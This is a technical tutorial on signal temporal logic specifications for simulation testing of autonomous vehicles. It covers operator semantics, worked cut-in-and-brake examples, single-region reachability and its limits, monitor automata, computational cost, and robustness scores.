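# Signal temporal logic specifications for testing autonomous vehicles, from single-region reachability to multi-vehicle behaviour

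## Signals, formulas and simulated drives

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for describing how measured quantities behave over time. An STL formula combines statements about numbers, such as "the gap to the car ahead is at least 10 m", with words about time, such as "always" and "within 3 seconds". A program can check the formula against a recording and return true or false. Engineers who test autonomous vehicles use these formulas to define in advance what counts as a failure and to describe the traffic situation a test must contain.

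Much of the literature on formal methods for driving uses little of what the specification language can express. *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving*, by Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, reviews papers in which the specification usually requires only that some bad condition never arises, most often a collision, too small a clearance or a departure from the lane. Real driving rules tend to involve more, such as an order of events, a deadline, an exception or one particular other car. STL can express these too, but the search then takes more effort and the formulas are harder to read.

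### What a simulation test consists of

The vehicle whose driving system is under test is called the ego vehicle. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical simulation of an ego vehicle. A perception system estimates the positions of other road users from camera, lidar and radar data. A planner uses that estimate to produce a short-term path, and a controller turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. The commands move the vehicle, which changes what the sensors detect at the next step. The simulator computes this loop along with the surrounding roads, buildings, pedestrians and other vehicles.

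The tester supplies the starting positions and speeds, fixed parameters such as the colour of a car or the light level, and input signals that vary during the drive, such as how hard another driver accelerates. The simulator returns a trace, the time-stamped values of all relevant quantities over one drive. The joint state is the positions, speeds and headings of all the vehicles at one instant.

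In the paper's smallest example, an ego vehicle with adaptive cruise control follows a single other car. The tester can vary only the other car's acceleration (between −1 and 1) and its powertrain mode (normal or sport), at 201 points in time. One such input is enough to make the ego vehicle hit the car ahead about 4 time units into the drive.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the same arrangement abstractly, with a system, an environment, and an adversary who chooses disturbances in the environment. The system and environment are fixed, so each series of disturbances $\mathbf{x}$ leads to one series of states, $\mathbf{s} = f(\mathbf{x})$. A failure is any state series that violates a given property $\psi$.

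In this set-up, the verdict concerns the ego vehicle and its environment jointly, since a requirement such as "the test vehicle shall not collide with pedestrians" is also a statement about the pedestrians. Testers do not need to look inside the driving software, because the monitor, the program that reports whether a formula holds, reads only the trace.

Monitoring gives a weaker guarantee than formal verification, which tries to prove that every possible behaviour of a system satisfies the formula. As Ničković (2008) explains in *Checking Timed and Hybrid Properties*, a monitor checks whether one behaviour at a time satisfies the formula and leaves coverage to whoever generates the tests. A "true" from the monitor therefore shows only that one drive satisfied the formula.

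### Formulas and when they are true

STL grew out of two older logics. Pnueli's linear temporal logic (1977) can express the order of events but not the time between them. Koymans's metric temporal logic (1990) added time intervals to the temporal operators. In 2004, Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković took a restricted form of metric temporal logic and added comparisons on real-valued signals. They first applied STL in industry to electronic circuits, including a flash memory cell. STL also suits driving well because it combines numerical conditions with deadlines, and Mehdipour and colleagues found that it was the preferred logic for formalising rules of the road.

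The smallest formula is an atomic predicate, a basic statement that is true or false at one instant. The driving benchmark *ScenicRules* (2026) writes it as $\mu := f(x(t)) \geq 0$, where $x(t)$ is the list of signal values at time $t$ and $f$ is any function that turns the list into one number. "The gap is at least 10 m" becomes gap minus 10 ≥ 0. Larger formulas follow the grammar

$$\varphi ::= \top \mid \mu \mid \neg\varphi \mid \varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2 \mid \varphi_1\, U_I\, \varphi_2$$

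A formula is the constant "true", an atomic predicate, the negation of a formula, two formulas joined by "and", or two formulas joined by "until" with a time interval $I$. Everything else is shorthand. "Eventually $\varphi$" means "true until $\varphi$", and "always $\varphi$" means "not eventually not $\varphi$". "If $\varphi$ then $\psi$", written $\varphi \rightarrow \psi$, means "not $\varphi$, or $\psi$". Many versions add operators that refer to the past. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one such version for driving scenarios.

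| Formula | True at time $t$ when | Driving sentence |
|---|---|---|
| $\mu$ (predicate) | the comparison holds for the values at $t$ | The gap is at least 10 m. |
| $\neg\varphi$ (not) | $\varphi$ is false at $t$ | Car B is not in the ego lane. |
| $\varphi \wedge \psi$ (and) | $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are both true at $t$ | Car B is in the ego lane and is braking. |
| $G_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ (always) | $\varphi$ is true at every instant from $t+a$ to $t+b$ | For the next 8 seconds the ego vehicle stays below the speed limit. |
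| $F_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ (eventually) | $\varphi$ is true at some instant from $t+a$ to $t+b$ | Within 3 seconds the gap reaches 10 m. |
| $\varphi\, U_{[a,b]}\, \psi$ (until) | $\psi$ is true at some instant $t'$ from $t+a$ to $t+b$, and $\varphi$ is true from $t$ up to, but not including, $t'$ | The ego vehicle keeps slowing down until it stops, at most 5 seconds from now. |
| $H_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ (historically) | $\varphi$ was true at every instant from $t-b$ to $t-a$ | Car B has been braking for the last second. |
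| $O_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ (once) | $\varphi$ was true at some instant from $t-b$ to $t-a$ | Car B was in the next lane at some time in the last 3 seconds. |

The intervals are measured from the moment of evaluation, not from the start of the drive, which matters when one operator is nested inside another. A whole trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at time 0.

### A car cuts in and brakes

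Suppose car B drives ahead of the ego vehicle in the neighbouring lane, moves into the ego lane, and then brakes. The trace has one sample per second. The lateral offset $d$ is B's distance from the centre of the ego lane, $g$ is the gap between the ego vehicle's front and B's rear, and $a$ is B's acceleration.

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
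| $d$ (m) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $g$ (m) | 18 | 17 | 15 | 12 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| $a$ (m/s²) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |

"No contact" is the formula $G_{[0,8]}(g > 0)$. The smallest gap in the table is 6 m, at second 6, so the predicate is true at all nine instants and the formula holds. It would also hold if the smallest gap were 6 cm. Because a true-or-false verdict doesn't distinguish these cases, many tools also compute a number, called robustness, that measures how far a drive is from violating the formula.

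The predicate $g > 0$ works here only because B stays ahead throughout. Two cars side by side in separate lanes have no gap in this sense, even though they are not touching. Tuncali and colleagues therefore use the shortest distance between the outlines of the two objects. Zeng and colleagues use the separation between two oriented rectangles, because distances measured along a curved lane become distorted away from its centre line.

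The second formula gives the ego vehicle time to recover after the cut-in. Whenever B is within 0.5 m of the lane centre, the gap must reach 10 m within 3 seconds.

$$G_{[0,4]}\bigl(d \leq 0.5 \rightarrow F_{[0,3]}\,(g \geq 10)\bigr)$$

Evaluation works from the inside of the formula outwards, one starting second at a time. At seconds 0 to 3 the offset is more than 0.5 m, so the "if" part is false and the conditional is true whatever the gap is. At second 4 the offset is 0.3 m, so the gap must reach 10 m at some point from second 4 to second 7. The gaps in that window are 9, 7, 6 and 8 m, so "eventually" is false and the conditional is false. "Always" requires the conditional to be true at every starting second, so the drive violates the rule, though narrowly. With a deadline of 4 seconds, the window would include second 8, where the gap is 11 m, and the same drive would pass.

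Both verdicts are correct, because the cars never touched but the ego vehicle took too long to restore its distance. A test that checked only for contact would have passed this drive.

The verdict on a trace can depend on conventions, such as how "until" is defined. The requirement "the gap stays at least 10 m until B is in the lane" is written $(g \geq 10)\, U_{[0,6]}\, (d \leq 0.5)$. B arrives at second 4, when the gap is 9 m, and the gaps before that are 18, 17, 15 and 12 m. The formula is true under the definition in the table of operators, which only counts the gaps before B arrives. But Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues (2018), in *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems*, point out that versions of "until" differ over whether the first condition must still hold at the moment the second begins. If it must, the 9 m gap makes the formula false.

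The end of the recording raises a similar problem. STL inherits operators designed for behaviour that goes on forever, but a trace ends. Bartocci and colleagues describe the common interpretation, in which "eventually" must come true before the trace ends, while "always" must only remain unviolated until then. If the recording had stopped at second 7, "the gap reaches 10 m within 3 seconds" would be false when evaluated at second 5, although the ego vehicle still had a second left. The problem does not arise when the outer "always" runs over seconds 0 to 4, because the last window closes at second 7 and the trace lasts until second 8.

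Ničković notes that a signal can drop below zero and recover between two samples, so the monitor reports that a property is satisfied when the real signal violates it. He suggests using a simulator that takes smaller steps near a threshold or, failing that, interpolating linearly between samples. Interpolation does not change either verdict on B's cut-in, but it gives a more precise time for the violation. B comes within 0.5 m of the centre at about 3.8 seconds, and the gap does not return to 10 m until about 7.7 seconds, some 3.9 seconds later. One sample per second is coarse for traffic; Zeng and colleagues describe their braking scenario in steps of 0.1 s.

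### Failures and target behaviour

Nothing in an STL formula shows whether its author wants it to come out true. The contact rule of Tuncali and colleagues, "the ego vehicle should not collide with an object", is a requirement:

$$G\,\neg(\text{distance} < \varepsilon)$$

with $\varepsilon$ a small threshold. A trace that makes it false is a failure. Developers want to see such traces, because they can look for what went wrong, and the hunt for them goes by the name of falsification.

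Zeng and colleagues instead use formulas to state what the traffic must do. In their braking scenario, the vehicle ahead has to brake harder than 3.5 m/s² for one second, starting between 0.8 and 2 seconds into the drive. If a generated trace makes this formula false, the monitor rejects it because the intended test did not take place, not because the driving software did anything wrong. Car B would not qualify, because it brakes hard enough, at 4 m/s², but only at second 5.

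A target that does fit B puts three events in order by nesting one "eventually" inside another:

$$F_{[0,3]}\bigl(d \geq 3 \wedge F_{[0,4]}(d \leq 0.5 \wedge F_{[0,2]}\; a \leq -3.5)\bigr)$$

B is at least 3 m off the centre at second 0, in the lane at second 4 and braking hard at second 5, so the formula is true. The drive is useful because it contains the intended cut-in and breaks the 3-second rule. A drive in which B never leaves its own lane misses the target but satisfies the 3-second rule at every instant, because the rule's condition never arises. Counting that drive as a pass would credit the ego vehicle with handling a cut-in that never happened.

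The two uses are logically related. "Always no contact" is false exactly when "eventually contact" is true, so a search for violations of one formula is also a search for drives that satisfy its negation. The difference lies in what the result means. Tuncali and colleagues count contact as a failure, but the braking specification of Zeng and colleagues includes it in the target. To check that the threat is real, the specification requires the braking vehicle to overlap with the ego vehicle on the path that the ego vehicle would have followed had it not reacted. A reader who saw only the contact clause could not tell whether contact was a failure or part of the target.

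A conditional rule combines both uses, since its "if" half describes a situation to bring about and its "then" half states what the ego vehicle must do. *STADA* (2026), a work on testing driving agents against specifications, expresses the conditions of such rules as temporal-logic formulas. For "if the ego is following another vehicle while the lead vehicle is moving", the formula requires that the ego vehicle is not yet close behind a moving vehicle in its lane at one step and is close behind it at the next. A tester needs drives in which the "if" half becomes true, because only those drives can test the "then" half. In the 3-second rule, B's arrival in the lane is the situation to bring about, and the ego vehicle must then recover the gap.

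## Failure as reaching one region, and what that leaves out

The simplest way to define a failure in STL is to choose a set of bad joint states and fail any drive that enters it. Let $R$ be that set, and let $r$ be the statement that the current joint state lies in $R$. The formula

$$F_I(r)$$

is true for a trace if the joint state lies in $R$ at some time in the interval $I$. The name for this property is single-region reachability. A region can be any set of joint states, even one that consists of several separate pieces. It can also change with time, like a junction that cars may not enter while the light is red. Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, call a target of this time-varying kind a tube.

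Collisions fit this form because the positions and headings of two vehicles at one instant determine whether they overlap. The region is the set of joint states in which the ego vehicle overlaps another road user. Leaving the road, breaking a fixed speed limit and coming within 1 m of a cyclist fit this form for the same reason.

Requirements usually have the opposite form, "always safe". If $r$ means "not safe", the requirement is $G_I(\neg r)$, which fails if and only if the drive enters the unsafe region.

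### What a single region makes easy

When failure means reaching a single region, a search algorithm has an obvious quantity to minimise. For collisions, Corso and colleagues suggest the miss distance, the distance between the vehicles at their closest approach. A drive that misses by 0.5 m is a better starting point for the search than one that misses by 5 m.

Engineers can also examine many drives at once. An ordinary simulation starts from one state and computes the states that follow. *A Toolchain for Verifying Safety Properties of Hybrid Automata via Pattern Templates*, by Frehse, Kekatos and colleagues, explains that reachability analysis does the same with whole sets of states. Tools often cannot compute these sets exactly, so they compute sets that are somewhat too large. If the enlarged sets never touch the bad region, no drive that the model allows can fail. If they do touch it,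 the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain only states that the model cannot reach. *STL Model Checking of Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, by Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues, points out that a car can run this check on the road by repeatedly verifying that no collision is possible over the next part of its planned path.

A related method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, computes a number for every state and starting time. In the convention of Hirsch and colleagues, a positive number means that a controller can complete its task from that state and time whatever the disturbances do, and a negative number means that some disturbance can prevent it. The disturbance can represent another vehicle. Chen, Tam and colleagues use it to represent another robot's behaviour in the experiments in *Signal Temporal Logic meets Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*.

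Tools for single regions also matured earlier than tools for temporal-logic formulas. In *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kochdumper and Bak (2023) observed that linear systems could already be checked fully automatically against unsafe sets but not against temporal-logic formulas, and they set out to automate the second kind of check.

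Finally, a single region leaves little to dispute, since the specification has no "until" with competing definitions. If the recording stops early, a contact that has already happened still counts, so the simulator can end the drive at the first contact. People can still disagree about the region, such as whether a clearance of 5 cm counts as contact, but they can see the threshold and change it. The only problem that remains from the earlier discussion of traces is that a brief contact can fall between two samples.

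### Predicates, vehicles and operators

Single-region reachability limits neither the number of predicates nor the number of vehicles. It limits what a formula can require of different times.

Combining predicates with "and" or "or" still gives one region. If $P$ is the set of joint states where $p$ is true and $Q$ is the set where $q$ is true, then $F(p \wedge q)$ means reaching the overlap of $P$ and $Q$, and $F(p \vee q)$ means reaching either of them. Corso and colleagues give an example from aviation, where two aircraft must never be both less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically. The formula has two predicates, but it describes one flat cylinder around one aircraft that the other must stay out of.

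The position of "eventually" matters with "and", because $F(p) \wedge F(q)$, unlike $F(p \wedge q)$, allows $p$ and $q$ to be true at different times. Two aircraft might pass within 400 feet horizontally while one is 3,000 feet above the other, and later fly at the same height 2 miles apart. Each condition has then been true at some point, yet the aircraft were never in danger. The position doesn't matter with "or", because $F(p) \vee F(q)$ is true exactly when $F(p \vee q)$ is.

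A failure involving many vehicles can also be described as reaching one region, because the joint state includes every vehicle. *Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections* (Munhoz Arfvidsson, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes each vehicle by five numbers (two for position, then heading, steering angle and speed) and stacks the lists of all $N$ vehicles into one. Seven vehicles form 21 pairs, so "some pair overlaps" is the union of 21 regions, which is itself a region. Quantifiers over vehicles shorten such a formula without changing what it describes.

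Temporal operators are what take a formula beyond reachability, though not every extra operator does. $F_{[0,3]}F_{[0,4]}\,p$ is just a longer way to write $F_{[0,7]}\,p$. But consider a rule with one predicate about one vehicle, that the ego vehicle must move at least once in every 30 seconds:

$$G_{[0,90]}\,F_{[0,30]}\,(v > 0.5)$$

A drive violates this rule if the car stands still, or nearly still, for 30 seconds. No single joint state is enough to identify the violation, since a car standing still at second 45 may have stopped 30 seconds earlier or only just then.

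### A proof by splicing two drives

We can prove that some properties are not single-region properties. The simplest case is "reach $p$ and also reach $q$". Let $p$ mean that the ego vehicle is at least 1.5 m to the left of its lane centre, and let $q$ mean that it is at least 1.5 m to the right. A drive that reaches both has swerved to both sides. The table gives the ego vehicle's offset from the lane centre in metres, with left as positive.

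| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drive 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | −1.6 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Spliced drive | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | −1.6 | −0.8 | 0 |

Drive 1 reaches only $p$, in its first half, and drive 2 reaches only $q$, in its second half. At second 4 they share a joint state: the ego vehicle is at the same point on the road, in the centre of its lane and heading straight at the same speed, and the other cars are in the same places. The spliced drive follows drive 1 up to second 4 and drive 2 from then on, so it reaches both $p$ and $q$.

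No region exists that a drive enters exactly when it reaches both $p$ and $q$. If one did, the spliced drive would enter it at some time $t$. If $t$ is 4 or less, drive 1 is in the same joint state at that time, so it enters the region too. If $t$ is more than 4, the same is true of drive 2. But neither drive reaches both $p$ and $q$, so neither can enter the region. The same argument rules out a region that changes with time, because the spliced drive always matches one of the original drives in both state and time.

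Failing to reach both sides can't be expressed as entering a single region either. Suppose a drive entered some region exactly when it did *not* reach both sides. The spliced drive and its mirror image, which swerves right and then left, both reach both sides, so both stay out of the region. They also pass through the same joint state at second 4, so the first half of the spliced drive can be joined to the second half of its mirror image. The resulting drive swerves left twice and never right, so it should enter the region, but all its states come from drives that stay out.

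The spliced drive might never occur in practice, because real driving software stores information that the joint state leaves out, such as its previous plan. The formula must still classify every trace it is given, and a region that worked only because of how one program behaves could fail after the next software update. If the software's memory does differ between the two drives at second 4, that is a reason to add memory to the state, as the main reply to this proof also proposes.

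The argument has a counterpart in the theory of fault-tolerant programs. In *Automating the Addition of Fail-Safe Fault-Tolerance*, Gärtner and Jhumka (2003) call a set of traces fusion closed if, whenever two of its traces pass through the same state, swapping their continuations gives traces that are also in the set. "Never $x = 1$" is fusion closed, but "$x = 4$ implies that previously $x = 2$" is not, because whether $x = 4$ is acceptable depends on how the program got there.

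Reachability tools have the same problem in practice. A tool that stores the set of possible states for each time does not record which drive passed through which state. Roehm and colleagues show that even exact sets therefore admit traces that the system cannot produce. When the sets are exact, these traces cause no false alarm for "never enter $R$", because each of their states occurs at that time in some real drive. They can cause one for a formula that relates several times. Kochdumper and Bak give an example in which a system satisfies its formula, but the earlier method of Roehm and colleagues classifies it as unsafe because of such traces.

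### Driving rules that depend on the past

Many ordinary driving rules depend on something that the current joint state doesn't contain.

| Kind of rule | Example | Formula | What the joint state leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | The ego vehicle stops at the line before it enters the junction. | $\neg\text{junction}\; U\; \text{stopped at line}$ | whether it stopped |
| Duration | The ego vehicle never blocks the junction for 5 seconds. | $\neg F\,G_{[0,5]}\,\text{blocking}$ | how long it has been there |
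| Response | After B cuts in, the gap reaches 10 m within 3 seconds. | $G(d \leq 0.5 \rightarrow F_{[0,3]}\, g \geq 10)$ | when B arrived |
| Repetition | The ego vehicle returns to the lane centre at least every 10 seconds. | $G\,F_{[0,10]}\,\text{centred}$ | when it was last there |
| Deadlock | Two cars at a junction do not wait for each other forever. | $\neg F\,G\,\text{both waiting}$ | whether either will ever move |

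A car that stopped at the stop line and a car that rolled through it can later be at the same point in the junction, at the same time and speed. If the junction is empty, a collision test passes both. For the response rule, suppose B is in the ego lane at second 7 with a gap of 8 m. If B has been there since second 4 and the gap has stayed below 10 m, the ego vehicle has missed its deadline, but if B arrived at second 6, the ego vehicle still has 2 seconds left.

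Badithela and Murray (2021), in *Synthesis of Static Test Environments for Observing Sequence-like Behaviors in Autonomous Systems*, give an example from the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a contest for driverless cars. One test was to park in a marked space. The organisers placed barriers and parked cars so that a vehicle had to reverse and pull in several times, adjusting its heading a little each time. The car's task was just "eventually parked", $F\,g$, which a car that drove straight in would also satisfy. To describe the behaviour that the organisers wanted to see, Badithela and Murray use an ordered list of intermediate states:

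$$F(p_1 \wedge F(p_2 \wedge \cdots \wedge F\,p_n)) \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{i=1}^{n-1}(\neg p_{i+1}\; U\; p_i)$$

The "until" clauses prevent the car from visiting $p_2$ before $p_1$, which the nested "eventually" operators alone would allow as long as the car returned to $p_2$ after $p_1$.

The deadlock rule in the table is harder to check because it has no time limit. Godefroid and Holzmann (1993), in *On the Verification of Temporal Properties*, contrast safety properties with liveness properties, which say that something good eventually happens. A tool can check a safety property by searching only for reachable bad states, but for liveness it must also search for cycles in which the system can run forever without the good thing happening. Schuppan (2005) developed a translation that lets safety-checking tools handle liveness too. A simulated drive always ends, so a tester cannot observe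 two cars waiting forever. In practice, a tester can set a limit such as 60 seconds instead, which turns the deadlock rule into a duration rule.

### Adding memory to the state

The strongest reply is that the joint state was too small, and that each of these violations would amount to reaching one region if the state also recorded the relevant past. Tripakis (2019), in *LTL Model Checking*, makes the general point that when a system runs alongside a monitor for a safety property, checking the property means checking whether the pair can reach an error state.

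Frehse and colleagues built such monitors for common types of requirement, including time limits on how long a condition lasts and deadlines for a response. Each monitor is a small machine with a few locations and, where time matters, a clock. It moves between locations when conditions become true, and one location represents an error.

A monitor for "B merges, then brakes within 2 s" needs four locations and one clock $c$. "Merges" means B's offset from the ego lane centre drops to 0.5 m, and "brakes" means its acceleration is −3.5 m/s² or lower.

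| Location | What has happened | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | B has no recent merge. | When B merges, set $c$ to 0 and go to Merged. |
| Merged | B has merged and $c$ is running. | If B brakes while $c \leq 2$, go to Braked. If $c$ passes 2, go to Late. |
| Braked | B braked in time. | Stop, or return to Waiting. |
| Late | B did not brake in time. | Stop, or return to Waiting. |

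In the earlier drive where B cuts in and brakes, the monitor waits through second 3 and moves to Merged at second 4. At second 5 the clock reads 1 and B brakes at 4 m/s², so the monitor moves to Braked. If B had first braked at second 7, the monitor would already have moved to Late.

The error location depends on what the sentence is for. If the sentence describes a manoeuvre that B must not perform, the formula for the violation is $F(\text{merge} \wedge F_{[0,2]}\,\text{brake})$. The error is then Braked, and the monitor returns from Late to Waiting in case B merges again. If the sentence is a rule that B must follow after every merge, the error is Late, and the monitor returns from Braked to Waiting. If B leaves the lane and merges again before braking, the clock restarts for the forbidden manoeuvre, because the latest merge counts. For the rule, the clock keeps running, because the earliest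 merge not yet followed by braking has the tightest deadline.

The complete state now consists of the joint state, the monitor's location and its clock. "The location is Braked" is a region of this larger state space, so reaching it is single-region reachability. For the two-sided swerve, the monitor needs only two yes-or-no entries, one for each side. The splicing proof no longer works, because the two drives now differ at second 4, where they used to meet. Drive 1 has "yes" for the left side and drive 2 has "no", so the first half of one can't be joined to the second half of the other.

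This reply is correct for nearly every rule that a tester is likely to write. (Frehse and colleagues mention an exception, a formula about a signal that touches a value for a single instant, which their type of monitor cannot detect.) But it does not make a collision-only test sufficient. Someone still has to decide that the order or the deadline matters and build a monitor to match. That monitor is another way to write the richer formula, and the error region has meaning only through it.

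Monitors also bring back some of the ambiguity that single regions avoid. Suppose the recording ends 1 second after B merges and B has not yet braked. Frehse and colleagues pass a run if it could still have continued in a way that satisfies the rule, but another tool could reasonably return "undecided". Their response monitor also requires the response to last more than an instant, because otherwise it might raise false alarms.

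### The cost of a larger state

Running the monitor on a single recorded drive takes almost no computation, since a program only has to update a location and a clock. The computation becomes significant when a tool has to reason about all possible drives.

If the property is to visit $k$ different regions in any order, the monitor must record which ones the drive has visited, and there are $2^k$ possible sets of visited regions.

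The construction in *Generalised Reachability Games Revisited* (2025) pairs every position in a game with a record of the targets visited so far, so ten regions give 1,024 copies of the original state space. The problem becomes harder when an opponent reacts, as other traffic might. Fijalkow and Horn proved in *The surprising complexity of generalized reachability games* (2010) that deciding who wins such a game is PSPACE-complete, so no efficient general method is known or expected. The problem stays manageable when there are few targets. *Generalised Reachability Games* (2026) adds tight bounds on how much memory each player needs. Most driving rules involve only a few events, so remembering which have occurred seldom takes up most of the computation.

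Clocks can add more complexity. Frehse and colleagues give the formula $G\,F_{[99,100]}(x < 2)$, whose automaton has 200 clocks. A person could build one with two clocks, because the formula only requires that $x$ never stays at 2 or above for a whole time unit after time 99. This simplification fails if each window depends on an earlier event, as in "every merge is followed by braking 99 to 100 seconds later", because the monitor must then track many merges at once.

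Reports differ widely on how much a monitor hampers the analysis. Frehse and colleagues tested one on a model of an electromechanical brake, whose caliper had to reach its position within 20 ms. The analysis took 29.4 seconds without the monitor and 31.7 seconds with it, an increase of 7.7%. Roehm and colleagues write that combining a system with a monitor typically makes it too large to analyse, and Kochdumper and Bak add that the results are often very conservative. The brake was an easy case because the braking request was present from the start and the clock began at the same moment in every run. In traffic, B might merge at second 3, at second 4 or not at all, and the analysis has to follow all these possibilities with different clock values.

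With several vehicles, the joint state may be too large even without a monitor. Chen and Tomlin (2015), in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems*, put the practical limit for Hamilton-Jacobi methods at about five dimensions, and three vehicles with five state variables each already need 15. Newer methods go much further. *Contract2Reach* (2026) tests a learned method on a 40-dimensional problem and compares its result with the exact answer, which is available because 39 of the controls act independently. This is rarely true of cars that react to each other.

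Another way to limit the computation is to break a formula into several reachability problems. Chen and colleagues match "eventually" with reaching a set, "always" with avoiding one, and "until" with reaching one set while staying inside another. For $F(p \wedge F\,q)$, a tool first computes the states from which the car can still reach $q$ in time. It then computes the states from which the car can reach one of those at a moment when $p$ is true. This takes two calculations and adds no memory to the state.

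A car approaching a fork can reach either exit but not both, so checking "reach $p$ and also reach $q$" takes more than checking each target separately. Chen and colleagues therefore keep track of which controls still guarantee each part of the formula. Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert (2026), in *Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, show that tasks with several targets, in a fixed order or in any order, can still be decomposed exactly against an opponent, but only under an additional monotonicity condition. They give a counterexample for when that condition fails.

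Munhoz Arfvidsson and colleagues apply this approach to a T-junction with three vehicles. Each vehicle must reach its exit, obey the traffic rules and avoid every vehicle with higher priority. The method plans for one vehicle at a time and treats the paths of the higher-priority vehicles as moving obstacles. This keeps each calculation small, but the safety guarantee depends on those vehicles staying within the space reserved for them.

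Roehm and colleagues leave the system unchanged and translate the STL formula into a logic that applies directly to reachable sets. In their example, a vehicle must keep up its speed until it has cleared a crossing. Computing the reachable sets took 3.8 seconds, and checking the formula added 0.15 seconds. To reduce false alarms, Kochdumper and Bak also record which starting states and inputs lead to which later states. In *Uncertainty Removal in Verification of Nonlinear Systems against Signal Temporal Logic*, Besset, Tillet and Alexandre dit Sandretto (2025) allow a third verdict, "undetermined", and recompute only the sets that cause the doubt. They tested this on an oscillator, not traffic.

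### No natural distance to the error state

Adding a monitor also removes the simple measure of danger that made collision tests easy to search. Suppose a tester wants a drive in which B merges and then brakes within 2 seconds, and the simulator has produced three that fall short. In the first, B merges and brakes 2.1 seconds later. In the second, B merges but never brakes. In the third, B brakes hard but stays in its own lane.

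The first drive is clearly the closest, but neither the monitor's location nor the number of remaining steps shows this, because both drives with a merge got as far as Merged and neither reached Braked. The clock would help with the first drive, which was 0.1 seconds late, but not with the last, where B never merged. In that drive, the shortfall is a distance in metres, and for a car that brakes too gently it would be an acceleration.

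A tester could combine these quantities into one score by choosing weights, for example by treating a tenth of a second as equal to 20 cm, but the choice would affect which drives the search favours. Collision testing does not require such a choice because the distance between the cars can be measured directly. Robustness provides a standard rule for computing a margin from the predicates in the formula.

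## Robustness: how far a drive is from violating a formula

The sign of a robustness value shows whether a trace satisfies the formula, and its size shows by how much. The idea comes from Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, who worked with metric temporal logic, the basis for STL. They compare two signals that both satisfy the rule "if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units". One satisfies it by a wide margin, but the other only just does, and a little noise makes it fail. Fainekos (2023), in *Testing "it" in an open world assumption*, gives their robustness as 5 and 0.5, respectively.

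Ideally, robustness would be the distance from a trace to the nearest trace with the opposite verdict, where the distance between two traces is their largest difference at any instant. *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) explains that this distance is hard to compute because it involves the set of all traces that violate the formula. Tools therefore estimate it from the parts of the formula. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) developed such estimates for real-valued signals, with variants that measure distance in time as well as in space.

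| Formula | Robustness at time $t$ |
|---|---|
| $f(x) \geq 0$ | the value of $f(x(t))$ |
| not $\varphi$ | the robustness of $\varphi$ with its sign changed |
| $\varphi$ and $\psi$ | the smaller of the two |
| $\varphi$ or $\psi$ | the larger of the two |
| if $\varphi$ then $\psi$ | the larger of "not $\varphi$" and $\psi$ |
| always $\varphi$ | the smallest robustness of $\varphi$ in the interval |
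| eventually $\varphi$ | the largest robustness of $\varphi$ in the interval |
| $\varphi$ until $\psi$ | for each possible end time, the smaller of $\psi$ then and the lowest $\varphi$ before it; then the largest of these |

A trace with positive robustness satisfies the formula, and one with negative robustness violates it. A trace with robustness 0 may do either. For example, when the gap $g$ is exactly 0 m, "$g > 0$" is false and "$g \geq 0$" is true, but both have robustness 0.

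Fainekos and Pappas also prove that if a trace has a robustness of, say, 6, every trace that stays less than 6 away from it at all times gets the same verdict. Robustness can underestimate how far a drive is from violating a formula, but it never overestimates it. For example, no drive can violate "the gap is at least 10 m or less than 10 m", but at a gap of 9.9 m the formula has a robustness of only 0.1.

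The guarantee holds only if each predicate's value is a true distance in the recorded quantities. If the trace records the gap itself, a 6 m margin lets the gap shrink by up to 6 m before the formula is violated. If it records the positions of the two cars, an error of 3 m in each is enough to use up the margin.

### The margin of the cut-in

In the earlier drive, where car B cuts in and brakes, the smallest gap is 6 m, at second 6. The no-contact rule therefore has a robustness of 6 m.

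Under the gap-recovery rule, whenever B is within 0.5 m of the lane centre, the gap must reach 10 m within 3 seconds. The table gives the two halves of the conditional for each starting second.

| Starting second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "B is not within 0.5 m of the centre" ($d - 0.5$) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| "The gap reaches 10 m" (largest gap in the window, minus 10) | 8 | 7 | 5 | 2 | −1 |
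| The conditional (the larger of the two) | 8 | 7 | 5 | 2 | −0.2 |

"Always" takes the smallest number in the last row, so the robustness is −0.2, which comes from B's lateral offset at second 4. This value doesn't reflect the ego vehicle's failure to restore the gap to 10 m. The largest gap in the last window is 9 m, 1 m short, and the gap at the deadline is 8 m, 2 m short.

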